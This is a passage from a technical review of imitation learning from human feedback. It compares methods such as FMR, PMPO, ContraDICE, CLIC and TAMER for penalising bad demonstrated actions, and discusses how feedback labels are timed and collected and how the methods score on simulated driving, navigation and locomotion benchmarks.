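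Beck and colleagues considered weighting each example by its probability under the current policy, so that the push away from bad examples would fade with distance. They decided against it because the pull towards distant good examples would fade too. FMR's gradient on a bad action has exactly this weighting, but FMR also keeps the ordinary cloning loss, so good examples retain their full pull.

Beck and colleagues tried two other losses. One raises the distance between the recorded and predicted angles to the power of twice the score. A score of 1 gives the squared error, and a score of −1 gives 1/distance², which is infinite at the bad action and falls towards zero further away. This loss cannot drop below zero, and one nearby good example can keep the policy in place despite several bad ones. However, the score stops working as a measure of importance when distances are below 1. At a distance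 of 0.5, an action scored 1 adds 0.25 to the loss, while a less valuable action scored 0.5 adds 0.5. Training converged only after they cut the negative scores to a tenth of their size.

The other alternative trains a second network to predict the score of any action in any state, and the car takes the action with the highest predicted score from a fixed list. Extra bad examples make the network's prediction for the bad action more certain without pushing the policy further from that action. The predictions depended mainly on the state and hardly at all on the steering angle. Apart from the brief moment of recovery, almost every action recorded in a bad position had a bad score, so the network could predict most scores from the state alone.

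The training data came from an hour of simulated driving: 20 minutes in the centre of the lane, 20 minutes of swerving, and 20 minutes of drifting to one side and returning. Beck and colleagues measured how long each trained policy drove before crashing or leaving the road. The signed squared error did best of the three losses. Over three training runs with eight drives each, policies trained with it lasted on average more than 1.5 times as long as policies that cloned the positively scored examples.

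The result shows that bad examples can be useful even with an unbounded loss, but the margin was measured in only three runs in one simulator and depended on careful tuning. At the original learning rate, the same loss kept the car on the road for about 6 seconds. Replacing each score with its sign raised this to about 30 seconds, and keeping the original scores but raising the learning rate worked at least as well. The limited steering range and the large share of good driving in the data probably prevented the runaway behaviour in the example.

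### Staying close to a reference policy: PMPO

A more general remedy is to add a term that keeps the policy close to one that already behaves reasonably. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives such a term from the aim of imitating acceptable actions. Its method, PMPO, starts with a reference policy, π_ref, which may be an earlier version of the policy being trained.

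Let g(a|s) be the probability that action a is acceptable in state s. Keeping only the acceptable part of the reference policy's behaviour gives an improved policy,

q(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) g(a|s) / G,

where G is the share of the reference policy's actions in that state that are acceptable. PMPO trains π to imitate q by maximising Σ q(a|s) log π(a|s). With simple yes-or-no labels, this amounts to cloning the accepted actions, which is the accept term. Rejected actions have g = 0 and drop out.

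To bring them back in, PMPO writes g as 1 − b, where b is the probability that the action is unacceptable. The same objective then splits into two parts:

Σ q log π = (1/G) [Σ π_ref log π − Σ π_ref b log π].

The first sum equals −KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant, so maximising it keeps the policy close to the reference. The second sum is the average log-likelihood of the rejected actions multiplied by B, the share of the reference policy's actions that are unacceptable. Rescaling gives a loss to minimise:

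average log π over rejected actions + (1/B) × KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the log-likelihood penalty from the start of the section plus a stay-close term. Since B is a share, the derived weight 1/B is at least 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/B with a single tuned weight for all states. Their full loss also includes the accept term and a setting that balances the emphasis on accepted and rejected actions.

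The stay-close weight decides whether the loss has a minimum at all. Take a reference policy that gives probability 0.6 to a mistake and 0.3 and 0.1 to two acceptable actions. Here B is 0.6, so the derived weight is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Using only the rejection and stay-close terms, training would settle as follows:

| Stay-close weight | Mistake | First acceptable action | Second acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|
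| 1 | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

At the derived weight, PMPO reduces the mistake's probability to zero and divides that probability among the acceptable actions in proportion to their original probabilities. A larger weight leaves the mistake with some probability, and a smaller one lets the penalty grow without limit again.

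The threshold exists because the two terms change at the same logarithmic rate. As the mistake's probability p approaches zero, the rejection term falls like log p and the divergence rises like −B log p, so their relative weights determine which dominates. FMR has no threshold because its penalty is bounded. The direction of the divergence also matters, because the reverse form, KL(π‖π_ref), stays finite when the policy stops taking an action that the reference policy takes, and so could not offset a penalty that falls without limit.

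Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the stay-close term on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. In each state, they drew four actions from the reference policy, ranked them with a learned critic, and treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Learning from rejections alone could collapse quickly without the stay-close term, and it worked well only with a stay-close weight above about 1.0. When accepted and rejected actions had equal emphasis, the best performance across all tasks required a stay-close weight above 0.5. Learning from accepted actions alone was insensitive to this weight. Fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma 2B, also required a stay-close weight larger than the weight on the rejected responses.

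ReNeg's arithmetic helps explain a threshold near 1. For a policy that outputs a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the rejection term is a negative squared distance and the divergence is a positive one, so the loss has a minimum only if the stay-close weight on the divergence exceeds 1. If the reference policy's mean is 0 and the rejected actions average −1, the loss is lowest when the policy's mean is 1/(weight − 1). This mean is 1 when the weight is 2, but 10 when the weight is 1.1, so a weight just above the threshold can still send the policy far from anything it has tried.

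### Which term is the regularizer?

In PMPO, the feedback is the objective and imitation is the regularizer. When the recordings come from the reference policy, KL(π_ref‖π) equals the cloning loss (the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded actions) plus a constant. Abdolmaleki and colleagues estimated the KL term this way from all 140,000 recorded episodes in a robot stacking test, where adding rejections to cloning greatly improved the reward. FMR reverses the roles by adding a feedback term to an imitation loss.

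Both methods add the terms together, but the distinction matters in practice because only one of the two feedback terms has a lower bound. Setting FMR's penalty too high makes the policy worse at the task but doesn't make the loss diverge. When Poole and Lee raised α from 1 to 100 on PathBB with 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations, success fell from 71% to 51%, while misalignment fell only from 9.7% to 7.4%. In PMPO, giving too little weight to imitation can make the loss unbounded.

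The roles also affect how far training can move the policy from where it started. PMPO can move it a long way by adopting the improved policy as its new reference, collecting judgements of that policy's actions and repeating the process. A critic or a reward model can supply those judgements automatically. A fixed set of labelled recordings has no labels for the new policy's actions, so PMPO can take only one such step. FMR was designed for this situation, in which the recordings remain the main source of good behaviour throughout.

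### Matching good behaviour and avoiding bad behaviour: ContraDICE

All the penalties so far act on single actions in recorded states. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) instead compares visitation distributions, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A policy that drives towards a hazard visits the same states as the bad demonstrations, so this comparison can penalise it before it makes the final bad turn.

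Their method, ContraDICE, uses a small set of good demonstrations, a small set of bad ones and a large unlabelled set. Let d be the visitation distribution of the policy in training, and d_G and d_B those of the good and bad demonstrators. ContraDICE minimises

KL(d‖d_G) − bad weight × KL(d‖d_B).

The first term draws the policy towards the good behaviour, and the second rewards it for differing from the bad. Subtracting a divergence can easily make a problem intractable, but here the outcome depends only on the bad weight. Expanding both divergences gives

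(1 − bad weight) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + bad weight × Σ d log d_B.

The last two sums are linear in d, and Σ d log d is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The objective is therefore convex when the bad weight is below 1 and linear when it equals 1. Above 1, the factor in front of Σ d log d is negative, so the objective curves downwards. Hoang and colleagues need convexity to convert the problem into an equivalent one for a critic, which is how they solve it.

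A task with one state and two actions shows the effect. Suppose good demonstrators take a safe corridor 80% of the time and a hazardous turn 20% of the time, while bad demonstrators take the corridor 40% of the time and the turn 60%. With a bad weight of 0, the best policy copies the good demonstrators. At 0.5 it takes the corridor 96% of the time, and at 1 it always does. At 1.5, always taking the corridor and always taking the turn are both local minima, so a policy that started close enough to always taking the turn would settle there.

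ContraDICE also contains a stay-close term, although the original objective hides it. Hoang and colleagues rewrite the objective as

(1 − bad weight) × KL(d‖d_U) − the average of a score under d,

where d_U is the visitation distribution of the good and unlabelled data combined. The score is high for state-action pairs that are common in the good data and rare in the bad. Raising the bad weight therefore weakens the pull towards the recorded data, which vanishes at 1 and becomes a push away from the data beyond that. In PMPO, too much emphasis on rejection overwhelms the stay-close term. In ContraDICE, the same setting strengthens the rejection and removes the stay-close term.

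The method estimates the score by training classifiers to distinguish good from combined data and bad from combined data. It then trains a critic on the score, replacing an exponential term in the derived loss with a linear lower bound because the exponential could make training unstable. Finally, it trains the policy by cloning the combined data, with larger weights on actions with higher critic values. These weights are always positive, so no log-likelihood term in the policy's loss has a negative weight, and the bad demonstrations affect the policy only through the critic.

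Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 combinations of data from simulated locomotion, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. In the locomotion tests, it received one good trajectory, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set that included 30 expert trajectories. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert:

| Method | Uses demonstrations labelled bad? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
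| ContraDICE | Yes | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with a bad weight of 0 | No | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | No | 56.6 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | No | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Yes | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | Yes | 9.2 |

The comparison between the top two rows is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the bad demonstrations. They added 15.3 points on average, though the gain varied widely. On one version of a task in which a robot hand moves a ball to a target, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while on a door-opening task the method already performed at expert level without them. Part of the average gain may come from tuning, since Hoang and colleagues chose the weight on the bad demonstrations separately for each task. The last two rows show that a method can have bad demonstrations and still not use them well. SafeDICE learns from bad and unlabelled data without a good set, and DWBC-GB is a simple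 adaptation, which Hoang and colleagues made for the comparison, of an older method.

### Why continuous actions are harder

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, penalising a mistake shifts most of its lost probability to the alternatives the policy already favours. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a policy that outputs a normal distribution can avoid a bad angle only by moving its mean or changing its spread. The penalty pushes the mean further from the bad angle, on whichever side it already lies. In ReNeg's example, the policy at −2 moved left because that was the quickest way to get further from −1.

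FMR's proposed continuous version would have the same weakness, but it would not push the policy away without limit. It would penalise the probability density at the bad action. If distances are measured in standard deviations, the push on the mean is proportional to 0.24 at a distance of 1, 0.11 at 2 and 0.01 at 3, whereas the push from a log-likelihood penalty grows from 1 to 2 to 3. The policy would therefore move a short way from the bad action, in a direction that depends on where it started, and then stop. If its mean coincided with the bad action, the penalty would widen the spread without moving the mean. Poole and Lee tested FMR only on discrete actions, so how it behaves with continuous ones is unknown.

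The missing direction has to come from somewhere else, and one possible source is a model of what the action will cause. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, add a safety term to the squared cloning error:

−weight × log(probability that the next state is safe).

One network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another estimates the probability that this state is safe, meaning the car can still reach its target without breaking a constraint. Training uses how a small change in steering would alter that probability, so the term pushes towards safer actions instead of just away from a recorded one. The term is also bounded, since it reaches zero when the next state is certainly safe. Nobody has to judge individual actions to produce the safety labels. States from successful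 runs count as safe, and states from failed runs count as unsafe unless they are close to safe ones. In simulated racing, adding the term improved constraint satisfaction over the baseline, but the method depends on both learned models being accurate near the limits of the car's handling.

A person can also supply the direction. In *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026), a teacher watches the robot and corrects it when it acts badly, either by demonstrating a better action or by indicating which way the action should change. Their method, CLIC, uses the corrected action to define a set of actions that could be acceptable, whereas most methods would treat it as an exact target.

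The simplest set contains every action closer to the corrected action than to the robot's own. If the robot acts at −2 and the teacher nudges it to −1.5, the set is everything above −1.75, which includes the best action at +1. Suppose the policy later overshoots to 2 and the teacher nudges it back to 1.5. The new set is everything below 1.75, and the two sets overlap from −1.75 to 1.75. Further corrections shrink this range. With several action dimensions, CLIC can combine multiple half-spaces like these into a shape close to a cone, whose width reflects how precisely the teacher indicates the direction. When the teacher demonstrates a complete action, CLIC can instead use a ball around it.

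The policy then learns to put its probability inside the set. For one correction the loss is

−log(probability that the policy chooses an action in the set).

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when all the probability lies inside the set. For a softmax policy, the push on the actions outside the set equals their total probability, so unlike FMR's penalty, it is strongest when the policy is almost certain to act badly. A good-or-bad label cannot provide the same benefit with continuous actions, because ruling out one exact steering angle leaves every other angle in the set. A policy that spreads its probability smoothly therefore already satisfies the loss.

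Li and colleagues compared CLIC with several alternatives on four simulated manipulation tasks, using a scripted teacher. One of them, PVP, raises the probability of the teacher's action and lowers that of the robot's action, but does not constrain the rest of the action space. With accurate corrections, PVP succeeded 44% of the time on a pushing task and never on the other three. CLIC with cones averaged 95%, about the same as Diffusion Policy, a strong imitation method that treats each corrected action as an exact target. The sets mattered more when the feedback was imprecise. With random noise in the corrections, CLIC with cones averaged 91% and Diffusion Policy 34%. When the teacher indicated only a direction, the averages were 93% and 1.5%.

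The shape of the set has to suit the feedback. When the teacher gave only directions, CLIC with ball-shaped sets failed on every task. In the example above, the largest ball around −1.5 that excludes the robot's action runs from −2 to −1, so it also excludes the best action. CLIC also requires more of the teacher than FMR does, since someone must watch the robot act and know at least which way it should have moved.

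## How are feedback labels collected and matched to actions?

An evaluative penalty applies to one action in one state, but a person watching an agent judges a stretch of behaviour. By the time the person notices a wrong turn and presses a key, the agent may have taken several more actions. Attaching the key press to the latest action would then penalise the wrong one, so the training software needs a rule for assigning it to earlier actions, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

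### Spreading one key press over earlier actions

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed an early rule for matching feedback to actions. It is part of TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Drawing on a study of human response times, they assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. They modeled the reaction time with a probability distribution and credited each recent action with the probability that the person was reacting to it.

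One of their tests used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up momentum. The car chose a new action about every 150 ms, and Knox and Stone treated every delay between 200 and 600 ms as equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, the credit divides as follows:

| When the action took place (ms before the key press) | Time within the 200–600 ms range | Credit |
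|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | None | 0 |
| 150–300 | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 | 150 ms | 0.375 |

TAMER learns a model that predicts the person's feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. After each key press, training moves the credit-weighted average of the predictions for recent actions towards the feedback received. This weighting is unnecessary when the agent acts slowly. In Tetris, where an action is the placement of one falling piece, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could label each placement directly.

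Knox and Stone argue that an attentive person already considers an action's long-term effects, so the rule only has to match each label to actions from the preceding fraction of a second. A trainer can object to a turn towards a hazard as soon as it begins, whereas a reinforcement learner must infer from a later reward which of many actions caused it. FMR also depends on the trainer's foresight, because its penalty does not pass a label back to the actions that led to a mistake.

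The best delay setting varies with the task and the trainer. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite typical feedback delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They used the COACH algorithm to train a robot that acted every 33 ms, and matched each key press to the action six steps, or 0.2 seconds, earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to a different task with a delay of just over a second. COACH also gives some credit to older actions, with weights that fade exponentially. In the robot experiment, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for an ordinary key press, but took almost four minutes to halve for a special strong reward, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence of actions at once.

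Supervisors sometimes delay an intervention deliberately. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied supervisors who take control when an agent makes a mistake. Some interventions were late because the supervisor failed to react in time, and others because the supervisor saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. If a supervisor intervenes only when a robot is about to hit a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. A longer window would include the original error, but it would also count harmless actions in between as mistakes. In their simulations, late interventions were less effective training data overall than prompt ones. They propose asking supervisors afterwards roughly how much error they tolerated, which people can usually judge even if they cannot give an exact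 delay.

### Labels that depend on the learner's skill

TAMER assumes that a trainer judges an action the same way even as the agent improves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback policy-independent. Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, suspected that trainers raise their standards over time, but had not tested this.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. In its first two attempts, the dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third attempt, it always took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously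 crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had already taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest safe route. People judged the same action in the same state by whether it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

A trainer can praise a mediocre action while the learner is poor and criticize the same action once the learner is good. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the learner's current policy. It can follow changes in the trainer's feedback because it receives new feedback throughout training.

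Labels fixed before training cannot change in this way. Suppose a labeller labels the first step of the detour +1 because all the previous recordings crossed the forbidden cells. At FMR's default settings, a policy that always takes the shortest safe route would then receive the full penalty of 2.30 in that state, and training would push it towards the worse route.

A labeller's standards may drift even when the behaviour is recorded and cannot improve during labelling. The dog in the virtual-dog experiment was not learning either, since MacGlashan and colleagues had scripted all three attempts. A labeller who has just watched several bad runs may likewise be too generous to a mediocre one. Fixing the criterion in advance and shuffling the recordings would probably reduce this effect.

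Beck and colleagues note that a fixed label can also mislead because a manoeuvre that is safe for an expert may be dangerous for a less capable policy. Their driving scores rate each action by how good it would be if an expert drove from then on. They consider this a minor problem in lane-following, where steering back towards the middle of the road is good for almost any driver.

### FMR's keyboard labels

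Poole and Lee collected human feedback for the navigation task by replaying the 50 imperfect demonstrations to an evaluator, who pressed keys to mark behaviour as good or bad. The evaluator gave positive feedback when the agent followed the intended route or moved towards it, and negative feedback when it diverged or seemed to diverge. Because a stretch that suits PathM may be wrong for PathBB, they collected a separate set of labels for each route. They did not label the expert demonstrations.

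The software matches each key press to the nearest recorded state and uses a 600 ms window to extend the label to earlier states. Presses in quick succession produce a stronger label. For example, suppose every press adds −1 to each step in the preceding 600 ms, and the evaluator presses the key three times, 200 ms apart. Steps in the 200 ms before the first press get a label of −3, and steps further away get −2 or −1. The penalty grows in proportion to the label.

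Adding up key presses can make TAMER abandon a behaviour that is still being rewarded. MacGlashan and colleagues rewarded a robot many times in quick succession for staying still, and later rewarded it once for the same behaviour. The robot then started moving, because the smaller total lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. FMR avoids this problem, as COACH does, because any positive label increases the push towards the recorded action.

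The length of the window involves a compromise. If delays are spread evenly between 200 and 600 ms, a 300 ms window contains the action that prompted the key press only a quarter of the time. A 600 ms window always contains it, and a 1,000 ms window adds another 400 ms of behaviour that the person probably did not mean to judge. Poole and Lee compared all three on PathBB, using 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations and adding FMR to the imitation method ReCOIL:

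| Window | Success | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| 600 ms | 70.8% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 75.8% | 11.9% |

Success rose with the length of the window, while misalignment was lowest with a mid-length window. The differences in misalignment are too small to identify a best setting, since two mathematically equivalent versions of FMR differed by two percentage points in another test on this task. The five-point gain in success from 600 to 1,000 ms could be real, but it comes from five training runs on one task. The short window may have done almost as well because an agent heading the wrong way usually continues for a while, so neighbouring actions deserve the same label. Precise timing should matter more in tasks where good and bad actions alternate quickly.

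With recordings, a simpler solution is to slow or pause the playback. Knox and Stone warn that slowing down a live task can change its character, and that a physical task such as flying a helicopter may be impossible to slow. Slowing a replay avoids both problems. At half speed, a reaction that takes 400 ms covers only 200 ms of recorded behaviour, and pausing after each action removes the delay.

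### Labels from a simulator

Poole and Lee generated labels automatically for their simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots. The simulator registers a violation whenever a robot exceeds its speed limit, and they converted these violations into negative labels. For the swimmer and the walker, they labelled every violating step. For the hopper, they started labelling when a violation began and continued for the next 50 steps. They also gave the walker negative labels on the 15 steps before each failure. The simulator detects a failure immediately, but the actions that caused it came earlier, so labelling the preceding steps assigns credit without a human in the loop.

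Automatic labels are consistent and take little effort to produce once someone has written the constraint as a formula. However, they make the experiment a weaker test of human feedback. Poole and Lee say they use the simulator's violation signal only for evaluation, but on these three robots the training labels come from the same signal as the misalignment score. Their results therefore show how well FMR learns from nearly ideal negative labels, and only the navigation results include a person's delays and judgement.

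An automatic judge can also be too narrow. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues compared 26 volunteers with a program that judged moves against one winning strategy for Pac-Man. All judged the same recorded games, and a reinforcement learner then used the labels to guide its choice of actions. The human labels produced higher scores. The program had marked good moves as bad because they differed from its strategy, whereas people could recognise several ways to win. Poole and Lee's speed limit avoids this problem because it lets the robot move in any way that stays below the limit.

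### Labels from a steering wheel

Beck and colleagues needed a score between −1 and 1 for each recorded driving action. They considered a slider but found it unintuitive because the right score can jump suddenly. For example, a driver heading off the road should get a very negative score until they begin to steer back, when the score should become slightly positive. In their method, Backseat Driver, the labeller turns a steering wheel to show which way the recorded driver should have steered, and roughly by how much.

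Let c be this correction, divided by the largest correction in the data so that it lies between −1 and 1. The conversion is

- score = 1 − |c|, if c points the same way as the recorded steering or is within a tolerance of about 5 degrees;
- score = −|c|, otherwise.

Suppose the recorded driver is steering left. If the labeller turns the wheel further left, with a correction of size 0.3, the action was in the right direction but too weak, and it scores 0.7. If the labeller turns the wheel right by the same amount, the action scores −0.3. Slow returns to the middle of the road therefore score lower than quick ones, as Beck and colleagues intended.

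The formula penalizes turning too sharply more than turning too weakly. A driver who turns left far too weakly, needing a correction of 0.9, still gets a positive score of 0.1. A driver who turns left slightly too sharply gets a negative score once the correction to the right exceeds the tolerance, even though left was the correct direction.

The conversion also discards the most useful part of the signal, the labeller's indication of which direction would be better (corrective feedback). The score keeps only how good or bad the recorded action was. ReNeg's loss can therefore push a prediction away from a bad angle in the wrong direction, even though the labeller had indicated the right one.

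### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study gave no feedback on about 30% of actions, even though the game paused after each one to give them time. Silence could mean approval, uncertainty or inattention. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have finished training. Welte and Rayyes describe an interactive method that instead treats a state as acceptable if the supervisor does not intervene. Late interventions would undermine this assumption.

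Cederborg and colleagues tested both what they told the volunteers about silence and how the learner interpreted it. All the volunteers first labelled games without any instruction about silence. They then labelled mirror images of the same games, after hearing either that Pac-Man would take silence as approval or that it would take silence as criticism. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards:

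| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful, and on board 3 it removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. Yet the learner did better when it treated silence as approval, even when the labels came from people who had been told the opposite.

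This result may depend on the quality of the recordings. Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every recorded action as good worked better than marking every one as bad, because the recorded play was better than random. In such recordings, an action that gets no feedback is more likely to be good, whatever the person meant by staying silent. Assuming that silence indicates a good action would be riskier for Poole and Lee's imperfect navigation runs, which circle the goal without entering it.

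FMR nevertheless makes a similar assumption. If the evaluator looks away during a bad stretch, behaviour cloning with FMR copies that stretch as if it were acceptable. A separate "not sure" key would at least distinguish the stretches the evaluator accepted from those that could be left out of training.

### Which labels earn their cost

Positive labels on the imperfect data appear to add little. Poole and Lee trained ReCOIL with FMR on the navigation task using both kinds of feedback, and then repeated the training with only the negative labels. Each cell gives success, then misalignment:

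| Route | Expert and imperfect demonstrations | Positive and negative labels | Negative labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 50 and 50 | 98.8%, 1.5% | 99.3%, 0.8% |
| PathM | 25 and 50 | 97.4%, 1.4% | 98.2%, 0.9% |
| PathM | 10 and 50 | 94.7%, 2.0% | 93.3%, 0.7% |
| PathBB | 50 and 50 | 91.9%, 4.8% | 93.8%, 3.6% |
| PathBB | 25 and 50 | 88.0%, 7.3% | 89.2%, 5.5% |
| PathBB | 10 and 50 | 70.8%, 9.7% | 74.6%, 13.4% |

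Removing the positive labels slightly improved both measures in four of the six cases. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, so the positive labels probably made no measurable difference. This makes sense because the imitation loss already encourages recorded actions, and only a negative label can oppose it. The possible exception is PathBB with 10 expert demonstrations, where misalignment rose by 3.7 points without them. Positive labels on the expert data, however, helped the walking robot, and they take no labelling time because software can mark every expert action as good.

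Negative labels have to be numerous enough to outweigh the mistake they target. Consider the junction where the recordings contain five bad turns and one good one. With FMR's default settings and labels of −1, the probability of the bad turn depends on how many of the five carry a label:

| Bad turns labelled | Probability of the bad turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
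| 5 | 0.38 |

An agent that always takes its most probable action would keep making the bad turn until four of the five examples had labels.

Poole and Lee tested coverage using 50 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations, keeping the feedback on a random 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the imperfect ones. Without feedback, misalignment was 11.3% on PathM and 15.3% on PathBB. With full coverage, it fell to 1.5% and 4.8%. Performance at 20% coverage was only marginally better than with no feedback, while at 50% it was slightly worse than with full coverage.

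The hopping robot followed the same pattern. Poole and Lee suggest that it needs many labels to override the dominant behaviour, because almost all its imperfect demonstrations begin the same way. The swimming and walking robots seemed unaffected by reduced coverage. The swimmer had little to correct, since ReCOIL alone exceeded the speed limit on only 0.3% of its steps. For the walker, the positive labels on the expert data may have compensated for the missing negative ones.

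Random selection may understate how efficient feedback can be, because it can drop the labels on a rare but important mistake. Poole and Lee hypothesise that negative labels matter most where a demonstration departs from the intended behaviour. This is plausible because the expert data are likely to contain a good action in a similar state, so the penalty can shift probability towards it. Deep inside a hazard, every recorded action may be bad. An agent that avoids that first mistake also never reaches the states that follow it, so labels on those states have little effect on its behaviour.

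The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Poole and Lee cite the hopping robot, which improved with labels they say were given only at departure points. But those labels continued for 50 steps after each violation began, and the push that took the robot over the speed limit must have come before the first label. A direct test would compare a training run with labels at departure points to one with the same number of labels placed at random.

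If the hypothesis is right, late reactions do the most harm where labels are most valuable, because a departure often becomes obvious only after it has begun. An evaluator working from recordings could rewind and label the first bad action directly, without relying on a fixed window.

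## How much does the penalty improve on cloning all the data?

With 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations, adding FMR reduced misalignment in all 20 combinations of task and imitation method that Poole and Lee tested. The median reduction was about two thirds. The quality of the resulting policy depended heavily on the underlying imitation method. On one task, a different use of the same labels did slightly better than FMR.

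### Five tasks and four imitation methods

Poole and Lee adapted their tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated environments that assign a cost when an agent breaks a safety rule. Its speed-limit tasks reward a robot for moving faster but assign a cost of 1 for every step above the limit. Its navigation tasks assign a cost for entering a hazard. Poole and Lee compute the misalignment score from these costs.

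Besides PathM and PathBB, three tasks set a speed limit, which is about 0.75 for SlowSwim and SlowHop and 1.5 for SlowWalk. The expert demonstrations come from an agent that learned to respect the limit, and they exceed it on at most 1% of steps. The imperfect demonstrations come from several stages of training an agent with no limit. Poole and Lee divide each policy's return by the expert's, so a return of 1 matches the expert. The imperfect data overlap most with the wanted behaviour on PathM and SlowSwim, less on SlowWalk, and least on PathBB and SlowHop.

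Each task has 50 imperfect demonstrations and either 50, 25 or 10 expert ones. Poole and Lee trained every combination with five random seeds. Each reported result averages the last ten evaluations of all five runs. Each evaluation has 50 episodes, so a result covers 2,500 episodes.

They added FMR to four base methods:

- BC clones all the demonstrations together.
- *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns a single function that scores every action in every state. The scores determine both the policy and the reward that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing.
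- DemoDICE trains a classifier to tell expert data from imperfect data, turns its output into a reward, learns a value function from that reward, and then clones the data with larger weights on better actions, as *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes.
- ReCOIL trains a critic to score expert actions highly and imperfect ones poorly, while keeping each score consistent with the scores of the states that follow. It also ends with weighted cloning.

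BC and IQ-Learn ignore which demonstrations came from the expert. DemoDICE and ReCOIL both use that information, but in different ways. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, the paper that introduced ReCOIL, write DemoDICE's objective as

KL(d‖d_E) + weight × KL(d‖d_I),

where d, d_E and d_I are the visitation distributions of the policy, the expert data and the imperfect data. The second term pulls the policy towards the imperfect data. Suppose that in a task with one state, the expert takes a safe corridor 90% of the time and the imperfect demonstrators take it 40% of the time. With a weight of 1, the best policy under this objective takes the corridor only 71% of the time. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, criticise similar methods for staying close to demonstrations that are safe but inefficient, because the policy inherits the inefficiency.

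ReCOIL avoids this pull by mixing the same imperfect data, in the same proportion, into both the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and then comparing the two mixtures. The mixtures match only when the policy matches the expert, so the best policy in the example takes the corridor 90% of the time.

This difference can matter a lot even without feedback. In one test by Sikchi and colleagues, the training data for a hopping robot consisted of one demonstration labelled as expert and a large set of mostly random behaviour that included 30 unlabelled expert demonstrations. Cloning the whole set scored 3, ReCOIL scored 98, and the expert scored 111.

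### Results with behaviour cloning

The table gives the results for BC with 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations. Performance means success rate on the two navigation tasks and return on the other three.

| Task | Performance, BC alone | Performance, BC with FMR | Misalignment, BC alone | Misalignment, BC with FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 37% | 88% | 42% | 10% |
| PathBB | 34% | 65% | 39% | 20% |
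| SlowSwim | 0.95 | 0.95 | 18% | 3% |
| SlowHop | 1.26 | 1.05 | 51% | 20% |
| SlowWalk | 0.99 | 0.79 | 42% | 21% |

The benefit was clearest on PathM, where the agent reached the goal more than twice as often and broke the constraint a quarter as often. The gains on PathBB were smaller, and smaller still with 10 expert demonstrations, where misalignment fell only from 44% to 33%. Poole and Lee attribute this to the low overlap, which leaves little useful behaviour for the labels to identify.

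Adding FMR lowered BC's return on both legged robots, but this is a drawback only on SlowWalk. On SlowHop, BC's extra return came from speeding, so the fall from 1.26 to 1.05 brings the robot closer to the intended behaviour. On SlowWalk, BC alone already matched the expert's return, and adding FMR lowered it by a fifth. The expert earns a return of 1 while almost always staying below the speed limit, so obeying the limit does not require a lower return. The penalty may have moved some probability from fast steps to actions that unbalance the robot. IQ-Learn's return also fell, from 1.06 to 0.86, as its misalignment fell from 43% to 18%, but ReCOIL's misalignment fell from 24% to 6% while its return stayed at about 0.92.

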